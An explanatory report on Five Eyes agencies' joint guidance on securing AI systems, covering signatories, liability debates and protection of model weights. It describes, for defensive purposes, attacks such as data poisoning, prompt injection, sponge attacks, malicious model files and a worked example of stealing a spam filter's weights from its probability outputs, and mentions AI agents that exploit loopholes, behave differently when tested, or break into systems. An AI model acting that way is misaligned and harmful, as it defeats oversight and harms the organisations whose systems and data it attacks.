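# Five Eyes joint guidance on deploying and securing AI systems

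## The agencies, their joint publications and how they are signed

Since November 2023, the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have published joint advice on the security of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The six core documents cover building AI systems, running them, protecting the data that goes into them and, most recently, keeping control of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks through other software without a person approving each step. The advice is public and voluntary, and is intended for companies and public bodies. Agencies from outside the five countries also signed three of the six documents.

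### The alliance and its agencies

The five countries form the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance. It began with a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share signals intelligence, which is information gathered by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade. According to the legal blog Alston Privacy, the members' cyber security agencies now also exchange information about threats to computer networks and issue joint guidance for critical infrastructure and private companies.

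Seven agencies from the five countries appear again and again on the AI documents. Five of them are signals intelligence services or sit inside one:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the signals intelligence service of the United States.
- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-UK) is part of Government Communications Headquarters, or GCHQ.
- The Australian Cyber Security Centre belongs to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), and the documents therefore write "ASD's ACSC".
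- The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, or Cyber Centre, is part of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE).
- New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB).

The other two are American and are not signals intelligence agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security that helps companies and government departments defend their networks. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the federal police and domestic security service.

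In four of the five countries, the body that advises the public on cyber defence is part of the organisation that intercepts foreign communications. In the United States, a separate civilian agency gives this advice, although the NSA wrote two of the six AI documents.

The NSA acted through its Artificial Intelligence Security Center (AISC), which it set up in September 2023 inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The AISC's job is to detect and counter weaknesses in AI systems; work with industry, national laboratories, universities and selected foreign partners; develop and promote good security practice; and keep the NSA ahead of its adversaries' techniques (NSA, 2024). When the center released its first publication in April 2024, the NSA announced that a series would follow on data security, content authenticity, model security, identity management, testing and red teaming (attacking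 a system to find its faults), incident response and recovery. By the end of May 2025, the center had published on the first two subjects.

### Models, weights, training data and the three security goals

"AI" has a narrow meaning in the earlier documents. NCSC-UK's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (November 2023) uses it only for machine learning, which it describes as software with a component, the model, that finds patterns in data without rules programmed by a human. This excludes older systems that run on hand-written rules.

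A spam filter makes a small example. Suppose the filter counts how often each word occurs in an email and gives every word a number, its weight. It then computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the count of word i and wᵢ is the weight of that word, and it converts the score into a probability p, between 0 and 1, that the email is spam. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the answers useless. Training corrects them. The developer runs the filter on thousands of emails that people have already labelled, with y = 1 for spam and y = 0 for ordinary mail, and after each one adjusts every weight a little:

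new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η(y − p)xᵢ

Here η is a small constant that sets the size of the step. If the filter gave a spam message a probability of only 0.2, then y − p is 0.8 and every word in that message gains weight. After enough examples the word "lottery" carries a high weight, though no programmer wrote a rule about lotteries. The labelled emails are the training data. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn in a broadly similar way, but they have billions of weights in many layers and learn to predict the next piece of a text.

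Much of the joint guidance is based on two facts about security that follow from this arithmetic. The first is that training may take a great deal of computing time and data, but it produces a file of numbers, the weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. For this reason, NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) calls model weights "the essence of the AI system". The second is that anyone who controls the training data can influence the weights. If an attacker gets a few hundred messages containing some odd word into a spam filter's training set, all labeled "ordinary mail", the weight of that word falls, and spam containing it will later get through. This is called data poisoning, and checking the filter's code won't reveal it because the code hasn't changed. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) makes the general point that a model learns its decision logic from data, so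 manipulating the data manipulates the logic.

Security specialists have long sorted such harms under three goals. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) takes its definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body:

- Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. Someone who steals the weights breaches it, and so does someone who questions a model until it gives up private details from its training data.
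- Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the information. Data poisoning breaches it.
- Availability means that people who need the system can reach it, on time and reliably. An attacker can breach it by sending a model requests that use up as much computing power as possible, a method for which the term is "sponge attack".

The NSA's first goal for its AI center and for the April 2024 document was to improve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. These categories fit AI well enough, but prompt injection, one of the most common attacks on language models, can involve more than one of them. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them as if its operator had written them. This corrupts the system's behaviour without altering the weights or the training data, and may cause the system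 to leak confidential files. Specialists use the term adversarial machine learning for all attacks that exploit weaknesses particular to machine learning.

"Security" in these documents also covers less than "safety" does in everyday talk about AI. The 2023 guidelines include security testing before release but exclude tests for safety and fairness, even though their introduction describes cyber security as a precondition for both. In the December 2025 document, safety means physical safety around machinery, and the agencies refer readers to NIST for bias, ethics and harmful content. The scope had widened somewhat by May 2026, when the agencies discussed AI agents that exploit loopholes in their instructions or behave differently when tested.

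The definition of AI also changed. Both 2025 documents use the one in a US statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which is broader than machine learning and covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. In December 2025 the agencies added a note that other jurisdictions may define the term differently. This was sensible because six of the seven countries whose agencies signed have no reason to follow the US Code.

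### The six publications

The documents build on one another. In November 2023, NCSC-UK and CISA published guidelines for organisations that make AI systems, arranged by stage: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Two months later, Australia's centre, ASD's ACSC, addressed users in *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, which it announced in *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024). The NSA's April 2024 document expands on the last two stages of the 2023 guidelines and adopts mitigations from the Australian text. Its May 2025 sequel focuses on data. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC extended the advice to operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as power plants and water works. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers agents.

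| Date | Publication | Lead agency | Signatories | Audience | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2023 | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | NCSC-UK, with CISA | 23 agencies in 18 countries, among them all seven Five Eyes agencies | Providers of AI systems, whether they train a model or build on someone else's | Security at each stage of an AI system's life |
| 23–24 January 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | ASD’s ACSC | 15 agencies in 11 countries, among them all seven | Medium-sized and large organisations that use AI | Threats to users of AI and ways to manage them |
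| 15 April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA | The seven Five Eyes agencies | Organisations that run AI systems made by others on their own premises or in a private cloud | Protecting the deployed system and its weights |
| 22 May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA | Six agencies in four countries: the seven without Canada's | Organisations that use AI in daily operations, especially defence suppliers, US government bodies and critical infrastructure | Data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift |
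| 3 December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | CISA and ASD's ACSC | Nine agencies in seven countries: the seven plus Germany's and the Netherlands' | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | AI in systems that control physical equipment |
| 1 May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | ASD’s ACSC | Six agencies in five countries: the seven without the FBI | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Risks of AI agents and controls for them |

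The January 2024 document has two dates because CISA (2024) announced it on the 23rd and the Australians on the 24th. The count of 15 includes two Japanese bodies and New Zealand's computer emergency team, CERT NZ, as a separate signatory. This matches the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), which credits the Australian centre and 14 other agencies from 10 countries.

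Australia's centre appears to have led the May 2026 document, but this is an inference, because the six agencies describe themselves only as co-authors. The centre is listed first, the Commonwealth of Australia holds the copyright, and the contact details on the last page are Australian. However, CISA (2026) listed itself first and the Australians second in its bulletin of 1 May. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) has the same date and lists the same six agencies, with Australia's first.

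The table lists only technical guidance, so it omits a short statement that the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) issued on 22 June 2026, calling on senior managers to prepare for attacks that use the most advanced AI models. The agency heads expected those models to change both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) lists four actions for managers: assessing the risk, putting basic security practices first, giving security staff authority and money, and staying involved. The statement covers the use of AI to attack ordinary computer systems, while the six documents in the table are mainly about protecting AI systems.

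### What a co-seal means

The agencies call signing a document jointly "co-sealing". One agency, sometimes two, leads the work on a document, and the others add their names and seals. When the 2023 guidelines came out, NCSC-UK's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* described them as led and developed by the UK and reported that agencies from 17 other countries would "endorse and co-seal" them.

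It is hard for outsiders to tell how much a co-sealing agency contributes to the wording, because descriptions of the agencies' roles vary. According to the same British announcement, NCSC-UK and CISA "developed" the guidelines "in cooperation with" industry experts and the 21 other bodies. CISA wrote that the Australians led the January 2024 guidance and that the other agencies "collaborated". The two NSA documents list all the signatories as authors, but in its release on the data document, the NSA (2025) listed the same six agencies, including itself, as "co-sealing" it. "Author" therefore probably covers everything from drafting chapters to approving a finished text.

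The NSA's leading role shows in the American sources it used. In the April 2024 document, it linked many recommendations to the matching items in CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a US checklist of basic protections. A year later, it took its definition of data security from a lexicon of the US intelligence agencies and its encryption requirements from NIST. A British or New Zealand company that follows the advice, which carries its own government's seal, is therefore mostly following American standards.

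An agency's seal on a document does not mean that the agency checked every line. In the May 2025 data document, a sentence on data management frameworks cites a NIST recommendation about digital signature schemes, and NIST's guide to risk management is listed under the wrong number. These are small errors in a document with 34 references, but agencies from four governments did not correct them before publication. The agencies state in a notice at the end that they used generative AI in preparing the text and remain responsible for its accuracy. There is no evidence that the AI caused the errors, and people make similar ones without it.

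Only some of the signatories of the January 2024 guidance are intelligence services. CISA is not one, and neither is the science and technology secretariat of Japan's Cabinet Office. ASD's ACSC announced the guidance as "co-sealed with the international intelligence community", which is therefore misleading.

### Who signs and who is missing

The 2023 guidelines have by far the most signatories, with 23. Besides the seven Five Eyes agencies, they include two bodies each from Estonia, Japan and Poland, and one each from Chile, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Nigeria, Norway, Singapore and South Korea (its National Intelligence Service). NCSC-UK's announcement omits Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, but the document itself includes it. The list is long partly because Britain had hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park a few weeks before. NCSC-UK presented the guidelines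 as building on the summit and as the first of their kind "to be agreed globally", which was an overstatement, since neither China nor India signed.

The number of signatories then fell from fifteen agencies in January 2024 to seven in April, all from the Five Eyes. The subject and the lead agency explain this at least as well as a weakening coalition would. The NSA wrote its April 2024 document mainly for the owners of US national security systems and the companies that supply the US military, though it noted that others could use it. Close allies were the natural co-signatories. In December 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre joined the seven in signing guidance on AI in facilities such as power stations and water works.

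Canada's Cyber Centre signed all three earlier documents but not the one of May 2025. Neither that document nor the NSA's release gives a reason. No evidence supports a political explanation, although this is the document that cites an executive order of President Trump's. British, Australian and New Zealand agencies signed the same text. The Canadian centre later announced in *Joint guidance on principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence* that it had joined CISA in the December 2025 guidance, and Canada also signed the agent guidance of May 2026. The FBI, which had signed earlier guidance, did not sign the May 2026 document, also without a public explanation, which suggests that one missing signature is weak evidence of a quarrel.

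US agencies sometimes publish without their allies. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA released an advisory accusing AI companies based in China of "distilling" American models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. The NSA's notice lists no allied agency. Allies may find such an accusation harder to co-seal than advice on encryption, because accusing companies from a particular country is a diplomatic act as well as a technical one.

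The executive order in the May 2025 document is a milder instance of the same difficulty. In a passage on statistical bias, the agencies write that Executive Order 14179 requires US government bodies to develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The next sentence gives a different meaning of bias, taken from NIST, under which a biased system is systematically inaccurate. The measures that follow address only this statistical meaning: auditing the training data, making sure it is representative, looking for unusual cases that break the model, and recording biased outputs so that they can be corrected. The order does not apply to British, Australian or New Zealand bodies, and signing the document did not change that, but their agencies did put their seals on security advice that repeats a political aim of the US government.

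### Contributors from industry and research

Companies and research institutes helped with some of the texts. The 2023 guidelines acknowledge 17 organisations, of which eleven are companies or parts of companies: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. The other six are the Alan Turing Institute, RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and two Stanford programmes, one on AI safety and one on geopolitics and technology. The list does not include Meta, which was then releasing its models' weights for anyone to download.

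The acknowledgement does not record who contributed what. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the main companies the advice was for, so they helped describe their own responsibilities. That probably made the guidelines more practical. It may also have made them less demanding, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without the drafts.

The December 2025 document from CISA and ASD's ACSC had different contributors: the oil company BP; the network and security firms Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks; and unnamed operators of Australian critical infrastructure. None of them develops large AI models. Several of these firms sell security products to the operators the guidance addresses, and the agencies state in the disclaimer that they endorse no company or product.

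### Markings, licences and legal force

The documents of November 2023, April 2024, May 2025 and December 2025 are marked TLP:CLEAR. The marking comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams use to show how widely information may be shared. TLP:RED restricts information to its direct recipients, TLP:AMBER and TLP:GREEN allow progressively wider sharing, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit apart from copyright. According to the December 2025 document, TLP:CLEAR suits information that carries "minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse". The marking does not imply that the contents were ever secret. The British and Australian licences also permit reuse. The Open Government Licence covers the text of the 2023 guidelines, and a Creative Commons licence covers most of the agent guidance, which anyone may copy and adapt with credit to the source.

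None of the documents has legal force. The agencies state this most plainly in the December 2025 disclaimer, where they write that the document sets no policy, requires nothing and leaves existing laws and regulations unchanged, and that anyone who acts on it does so voluntarily. The other disclaimers mostly protect the agencies. NCSC-UK and its partners provided the 2023 guidelines "as is" and excluded liability for loss, injury or damage except where the law requires it. The two NSA documents come without warranties or guarantees. The ASD's ACSC guidance on agents is general material that readers should not treat as legal advice, and the Australian government and its co-authors accept no responsibility for losses by people who rely on it.

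Ignoring the advice breaks no rule, and no regulator can penalise a company based on these documents alone. A company that follows the advice and still suffers a breach should not expect compensation from the agencies, and it cannot use the guidance as a defence under laws on privacy, product safety or critical infrastructure.

Legally, the guidance is a set of recommendations, but the tone is often firmer. The US Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, called the 2023 guidelines a "historic agreement" that developers must invest in protecting their customers. The data document uses "must" for some of what organisations should do with data from third parties, and in the agent guidance the agencies describe human oversight and rigorous monitoring as "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites".

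A recommendation can still become binding if someone with the power to impose it does so. In April 2024 the agencies advised organisations to consider their security requirements when drawing up contracts for AI products. If a customer copies a control from the guidance into such a contract, the contract obliges the supplier to follow it.

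## Building AI systems: the 2023 guidelines and who is responsible for security

The *Guidelines for secure AI system development* extended to AI a principle that the Five Eyes agencies were already urging on software companies. The principle, called secure by design, is that the maker of a product should carry the main burden of making it secure, and the customer as little as possible. The agencies and several partners published this advice in April 2023 and expanded it that October. In the October version, online as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*, they complained that software companies had relied on fixing flaws after customers were using the product, and had left customers to install the patches at their own expense. They said secure settings should come with the basic product, like seatbelts in a new car.

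The October text already covered AI models. Two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, explained why in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They argued that AI is software and that its developers should start with the security practices other developers already follow. For example, they wanted AI developers to assign public identification numbers to flaws in their systems, as is done for flaws in other software.

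The 2023 guidelines cover only machine learning, so they exclude a tax office's program that flags suspicious returns from a fixed list of rules. That program seems to fit the broad opening words of the statutory definition that the NSA quoted in May 2025. But the rest of that definition describes systems that perceive an environment, turn their perceptions into models by automated analysis and use those models to suggest options, so a lawyer could still argue that the program falls outside it. The 2023 definition is more practical for security because many attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning training data, exploit the way a model learns and do not apply to a program with fixed rules.

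When the guidelines came out, Claire W wrote on behalf of NCSC-UK in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* that the agency and CISA would review them regularly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) lists 27 November 2023 as both the publication date and the last update of its online copy, but a later UK code and a European standard build on the text.

### The four stages

For each stage of a system's life, the agencies describe what a compliant provider does, in sentences that begin "You assess" or "You document". They do not rank these instructions by priority or give a test for when a provider has done enough.

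At the design stage, the provider should carry out threat modelling, which means working out who might attack the system and how users, the organisation and wider society would be affected if someone compromised the model or it behaved unexpectedly. This helps the provider avoid the common mistake of defending an AI system only against attacks familiar from ordinary software. The provider should also treat any model it gets from outside as untrusted code, scan it, and open it only in an isolated environment. A model file is supposed to hold numbers, but some formats can also hold program instructions, which run when someone loads the file. The agencies cite a published demonstration in which one malicious layer of a model runs such instructions in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. A company that downloads such a model may give an attacker control of its computer.

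During development, much of the risk comes through suppliers, because an attacker who corrupts one popular component can reach everyone who builds on it. The agencies tell providers to obtain models, data and software libraries from verified sources, to hold those suppliers to the standards they apply to other software, and to keep an alternative ready for critical systems. Providers should also record where their training data came from, what each model is for and how it might fail. They should keep a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Without these records, a provider that discovers a break-in can't tell which version of its model is safe to restore.

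Deployment exposes the model to strangers, who may try to copy it without breaking in. A word-counting spam filter like the one described earlier shows how. Suppose the filter tells anyone who asks the exact probability p that a message is spam. Filters of this kind usually compute p from the score with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

and an attacker can turn the formula round:

score = ln(p / (1 − p))

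A message that contains only the word "lottery", once, has a score equal to that word's weight. If the filter returns 0.88, the weight is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. An attacker can recover the whole model with one query per word. A filter that returns only "spam" or "not spam" is much harder to copy. The agencies cite a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on stealing models through their prediction interfaces. Algebra this simple doesn't work on large language models, but an attacker can still collect their answers and train an imitation. NCSC-UK and its partners therefore advise providers to put controls on the query interface and to give users usable answers without unnecessary detail.

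The other main instruction for deployment is to assume incidents will happen and plan for them. Providers should train the people who will respond, keep offline backups of critical files, and give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. Free logs address a familiar problem with software, where customers discover after a breach that the records they need to investigate it came only with a more expensive subscription.

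Once the system is running, the provider should monitor its outputs and inputs. Monitoring outputs can reveal an intrusion, or data drift, in which the incoming data gradually stop resembling the training data. Monitoring inputs can reveal attacks in progress, such as an image that shows one thing at full size and another after the system shrinks it for the model. Attackers may also target the logs for what users typed, so the agencies class them as sensitive data. They also want providers to treat a major change to data, a model or a prompt as a new version of the software, and to let customers try it in advance. A customer may have tested its safeguards against the old model, and an unannounced update can invalidate those tests.

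### Security as a precondition of safety

The agencies called cyber security "a necessary precondition" for the safety, privacy, fairness and reliability of AI systems. They did not spell out the argument, but a simple example can supply it. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot and finds that it refuses dangerous requests. That result holds only for the weights, standing instructions and surrounding software that were tested. If an attacker changes any of these, the test no longer describes the system that people are using. The agencies did not claim that security is enough to make a system safe, and a chatbot that nobody has tampered with can still give terrible medical advice.

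Lai and Spring went further and argued that weaknesses specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can fool the model with a specially made input, but can also break into the computer it runs on, and attackers have well-established ways to do that. Their argument was sensible for the examples they had in mind, such as inputs that hide objects from security camera software. It is less convincing for a language model that reads a company's email, because prompt injection requires no break-in and works even when the system's conventional security is flawless.

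Some of the design advice limits harm whether or not anyone attacks the system. A provider should first be confident that AI is the right way to do the task. For example, a shop can tell customers where their parcels are by looking up tracking numbers in a database, which avoids the risk of an AI model making up a delivery date.

Where AI is the right choice, the agencies suggest that "there may be benefits" to using simpler, more transparent models over large ones that are harder to interpret. A person can read the weights of a simple spam filter and see why it blocked a message, but nobody can do this with the billions of weights in a large language model, which makes it harder to find out why the model failed or to satisfy an auditor. The agencies' caution is justified because simple models can't do some tasks, such as holding a conversation. The advice is most useful for narrow tasks,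 such as sorting messages or spotting unusual payments, that companies might otherwise give to a general-purpose chatbot out of convenience.

Probably the most important design instruction for safety is that providers should restrict the actions a model can trigger, such as changing files or sending its output to other systems, and add fail-safes outside the model if necessary. These restrictions don't depend on the model behaving well. For example, payment software that rejects refunds above £50 without a manager's approval would block an unapproved £5,000 refund, whether the model requested it because of an attack, a misunderstanding or a flaw in its training. The agencies also want users to opt in to riskier capabilities after an explanation.

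Under the guidelines, providers should release a system only after evaluating its security, for example with standard tests and red teaming, and should tell users about its known limitations. The guidelines don't cover tests for safety or fairness, so a provider could follow all the release guidance and still know little about whether its product is safe.

### Providers, users and the supply chain

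In the simplest case, one provider gathers the data and builds, deploys and maintains the AI system, and the user supplies inputs and receives outputs. The agencies acknowledged that this case was becoming uncommon, because providers increasingly build with other companies' models, data and services. They cited work by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, that distinguishes seven types of interaction in AI development.

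The central claim of the 2023 guidelines is that, in these longer chains, the provider of a component should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down, because users, including companies that build the component into their own products, usually lack the visibility or expertise to assess its risks. This conclusion also depends on a premise from the secure by design advice, in which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners placed responsibility with the manufacturer because responsibility placed there is most likely to prevent a compromise.

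Providers should build in protections where possible and make the most secure option the default. Where they cannot remove a risk, they should tell users what risks those users and their own users are accepting, and how to use the component securely.

Suppose a furniture retailer builds a customer-service assistant on an AI company's model. The retailer's software sends each customer's question to the model over the internet, through an application programming interface (API), and displays the reply on its website. The agencies define a provider in a note as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The retailer is therefore a provider even if it hired a contractor to write all the code.

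| Link in the chain | Provider | User | What the provider owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to retailer | AI company | Retailer | A protected and tested model; secure default settings; controls against attacks through the API; free audit logs; advance access to new versions; clear information on remaining risks and on what happens to the retailer's data |
| Assistant to customer | Retailer | Customer | A check on the AI company's own security; limits on what the assistant can do and which data it sends to the model; monitoring; plain guidance on how the assistant may fail, where messages go and which parts of security are up to the customer |

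The retailer appears in both rows. As a user, it is entitled to rely on the AI company for the parts of the assistant it can't inspect, but as a provider, it must answer to its customers for the whole assistant. The customers' only duties under the guidelines are those the retailer tells them they have, such as keeping a password secret.

Suppose someone types a cleverly worded message into the assistant and gets back another customer's home address. The AI company should have made the model as resistant to such messages as it could, and warned the retailer that some would still succeed. The retailer should have followed the principle of least privilege and given the assistant access only to the records of the customer who had logged in. The guidelines contain no rule for dividing the blame if both fell short. If the AI company gave a clear warning and the retailer ignored it, most of the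 responsibility shifts to the retailer.

The scheme is weak here because providers must protect users "where possible", and usually only the provider knows what is possible. A company that doesn't want to pay for a safeguard can say it cannot remove the risk, disclose the risk in its documentation, and leave the retailer to deal with it. By the agencies' own account, the retailer lacks the expertise to assess the risk, so it cannot challenge the company's claim.

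The AI company, in turn, sells the same model to thousands of businesses and doesn't know that this retailer has connected it to customer records or refunds. Some risks arise only from combining the model with the retailer's systems, and only the retailer can see how they are combined. This may be why the agencies aimed the guidelines primarily at providers that use hosted models or external APIs, such as the retailer, even though their central claim is that more of the responsibility lies further up the supply chain.

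### Whether voluntary advice can shift the cost

The guidelines do not require providers to pay for anything. A Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2023) at the launch described the recommendations as mostly general. TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say* reported fears among security professionals that the guidelines did too little to protect developers or users. The companies that helped with the text made no commitments by doing so. Computer Weekly's *NCSC publishes landmark guidelines on AI cyber security* stated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had co-sealed the guidelines, but only public bodies co-sealed them, and Amazon is not among the contributors.

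The economic objection is that providers have little reason to spend money on other people's security. *A Crossroads for UK Cyber Strategy*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how technology companies use their terms of service to leave the risk with buyers, users and ultimately society. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) similarly argues that, without liability, software sellers in general have every incentive to rush poor products to market.

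The agencies argue that fixing security late costs the provider more. According to the guidelines, early investment "will prevent costly redesigns later". In the October 2023 advice, the agencies conceded that secure by design may raise development costs but expected it to reduce the manufacturer's spending on maintenance and patches in the long term. Lai and Spring described the problem as technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. They called AI the "high interest credit card" of technical debt, a phrase from the title of a Google paper that the guidelines also cite. In a 2023 speech reported in Pinsent Masons' *NCSC chief calls for secure AI by design*, Lindy Cameron, then head of NCSC-UK, said that nobody could rely on adding security to the technology years later.

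A little arithmetic shows how far this answer goes. Let C be the cost of building a safeguard at the design stage, M the money the provider itself later saves on patches and redesign, and H the harm that the safeguard spares everyone else. The safeguard is worth building for society as a whole if

C < M + H

but a provider that bears none of the harm profits from it only if

C < M

If C is £1 million, M is £400,000 and H is £3 million, society gains £2.4 million from the safeguard and the provider loses £600,000. The agencies' argument is about M, so it can persuade a provider that has underestimated its future repair bills, and there are probably many of those. It gives the provider in this example no reason to add the safeguard, because that provider has already estimated M correctly. A damaged reputation would shift some of H onto the provider, but only if customers can tell which products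 are secure. The guidelines give no figure for M. It may also be smaller for AI than for other software, since a company that expects to replace its model within a year has less reason to worry about maintenance costs.

Senior people at both of the agencies that led the guidelines have since accepted much of the objection. In August 2024 Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, backed legislation to create a "liability regime" for software (Mitchell, 2024, *Easterly pushes for software 'liability regime' as part of secure by design*). NCSC-UK's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote in 2025 that companies know how to build secure products but that the commercial incentives to do so "are not sufficient". In the same post, covered in The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall*, the agency wrote that customers, insurers, government and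 society bear the cost of underinvestment. Joe Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, gave The Record the example of internet-connected devices, whose makers kept using easily guessed default passwords until the British government passed a law against them.

People who want to shift the cost to sellers disagree about how. The 2023 US cybersecurity strategy called for companies to be liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions with their software, though a writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, thought one would normally assume that idea dead under President Trump. Another Lawfare article also describes the seller as better placed than the user to fix vulnerabilities, but argues for stricter federal software requirements and more openness from vendors to lawsuits. Trump narrowed the scope for federal requirements in June 2025, when he scrapped the rule that companies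 selling software to the US government must attest to its security. Jack Cable, formerly of CISA, favours pressure from customers, according to *Former CISA officials call for market incentives as next step* (Beard, 2025). Large buyers can apply that pressure, but the furniture retailer probably cannot.

The European Union has gone further. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main obligations apply from December 2027, regulators will be able to fine makers of insecure products up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. New EU product liability rules, due in national law by December 2026, extend strict liability to software, including defects caused by missing security updates, so an injured person need not prove carelessness. However, the EU withdrew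 a separate proposal on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a continuing debate over how to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain.

Britain, whose agency led the guidelines, has so far relied on voluntary codes. In its October 2026 budget the government promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against such liability, arguing that it would stifle innovation. In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, Ciaran Martin (2026), the first head of NCSC-UK, criticises the leading AI companies for asking governments and the security industry to deal with the consequences of their products. He wants the companies to propose a realistic system of legal accountability for what their AI agents do.

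The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is also consulting on whether to treat software and AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. That change might do little for the people in the retailer example. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, the Act lets consumers claim for personal injury and certain property damage. The retailer is not a consumer, and a leaked home address is not a personal injury or property damage.

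## Deploying AI systems and protecting model weights

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA led in April 2024, is for organisations that take an AI system someone else developed and run it on their own premises or in a private cloud, meaning cloud computers reserved for one customer. The agencies intended it mainly for "high-threat, high-value environments". It is not meant for the furniture retailer, which uses an AI company's model through an API while the weights stay on the AI company's computers. NCSC-NZ's *Deploying artificial intelligence (AI) systems securely* (2024) states this exclusion most plainly, describing the advice as "not intended for organisations that consume AI services operated by external providers".

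Suppose a company that makes parts for military aircraft licenses a language model with 70 billion parameters, or weights. It runs the model on its own servers because its engineers want to ask about drawings that must not leave the building. The manufacturer has taken on much of the security work that the AI company does for the retailer, and the file of weights it now holds is valuable enough to steal.

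### One model file, from delivery to deletion

Before the AI system is delivered, the agencies want the manufacturer to require a threat model from the system's main developer, so that the team installing the system can look for gaps in its own defences. A company that pays for a licence can put this requirement in the contract, but one that downloads a free model usually has nobody to ask. If a supplier can't meet the organisation's standards, the agencies say the organisation should understand the risk and accept it.

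The agencies advise inspecting the model file in a secure development zone, where hostile code can do little damage, before running it on the company's main network. They also advise scanning it with AI-specific tools "if and when available". The manufacturer should then confirm where the file came from and that nobody has changed it. A hash can reveal a change only if the correct hash comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because an intruder who takes over a download site can replace both the model and the hash beside it. A digital signature is stronger because the developer makes it with a private key that the download site never holds.

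Tampering with shared models is a realistic worry. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system carried out a break-in from start to finish at Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. A signature would have protected users from such tampering, but not from a developer who signed a bad model, because it identifies the signer and does not show whether the model is any good.

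The Five Eyes agencies advise the manufacturer to store a hash and an encrypted copy of the release in a tamper-proof archive and to keep the keys elsewhere. They also suggest encrypting model files to protect their confidentiality and integrity. This advice is slightly imprecise, because basic encryption hides a file's contents but does not reliably reveal changes to them. To detect changes, the manufacturer needs a signature or a form of encryption with a built-in integrity check.

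The model then runs in a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine with as few connections to other systems as possible. A firewall with an allow list blocks every connection that the company hasn't approved. Any hostile code that the inspection missed may still run, but it shouldn't be able to reach the drawings or the internet.

Engineers reach the model through an internal API, which should check who they are and what they may do. It should also screen their inputs, partly to reduce prompt injection. Criminals profit from companies that skip the identity check. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

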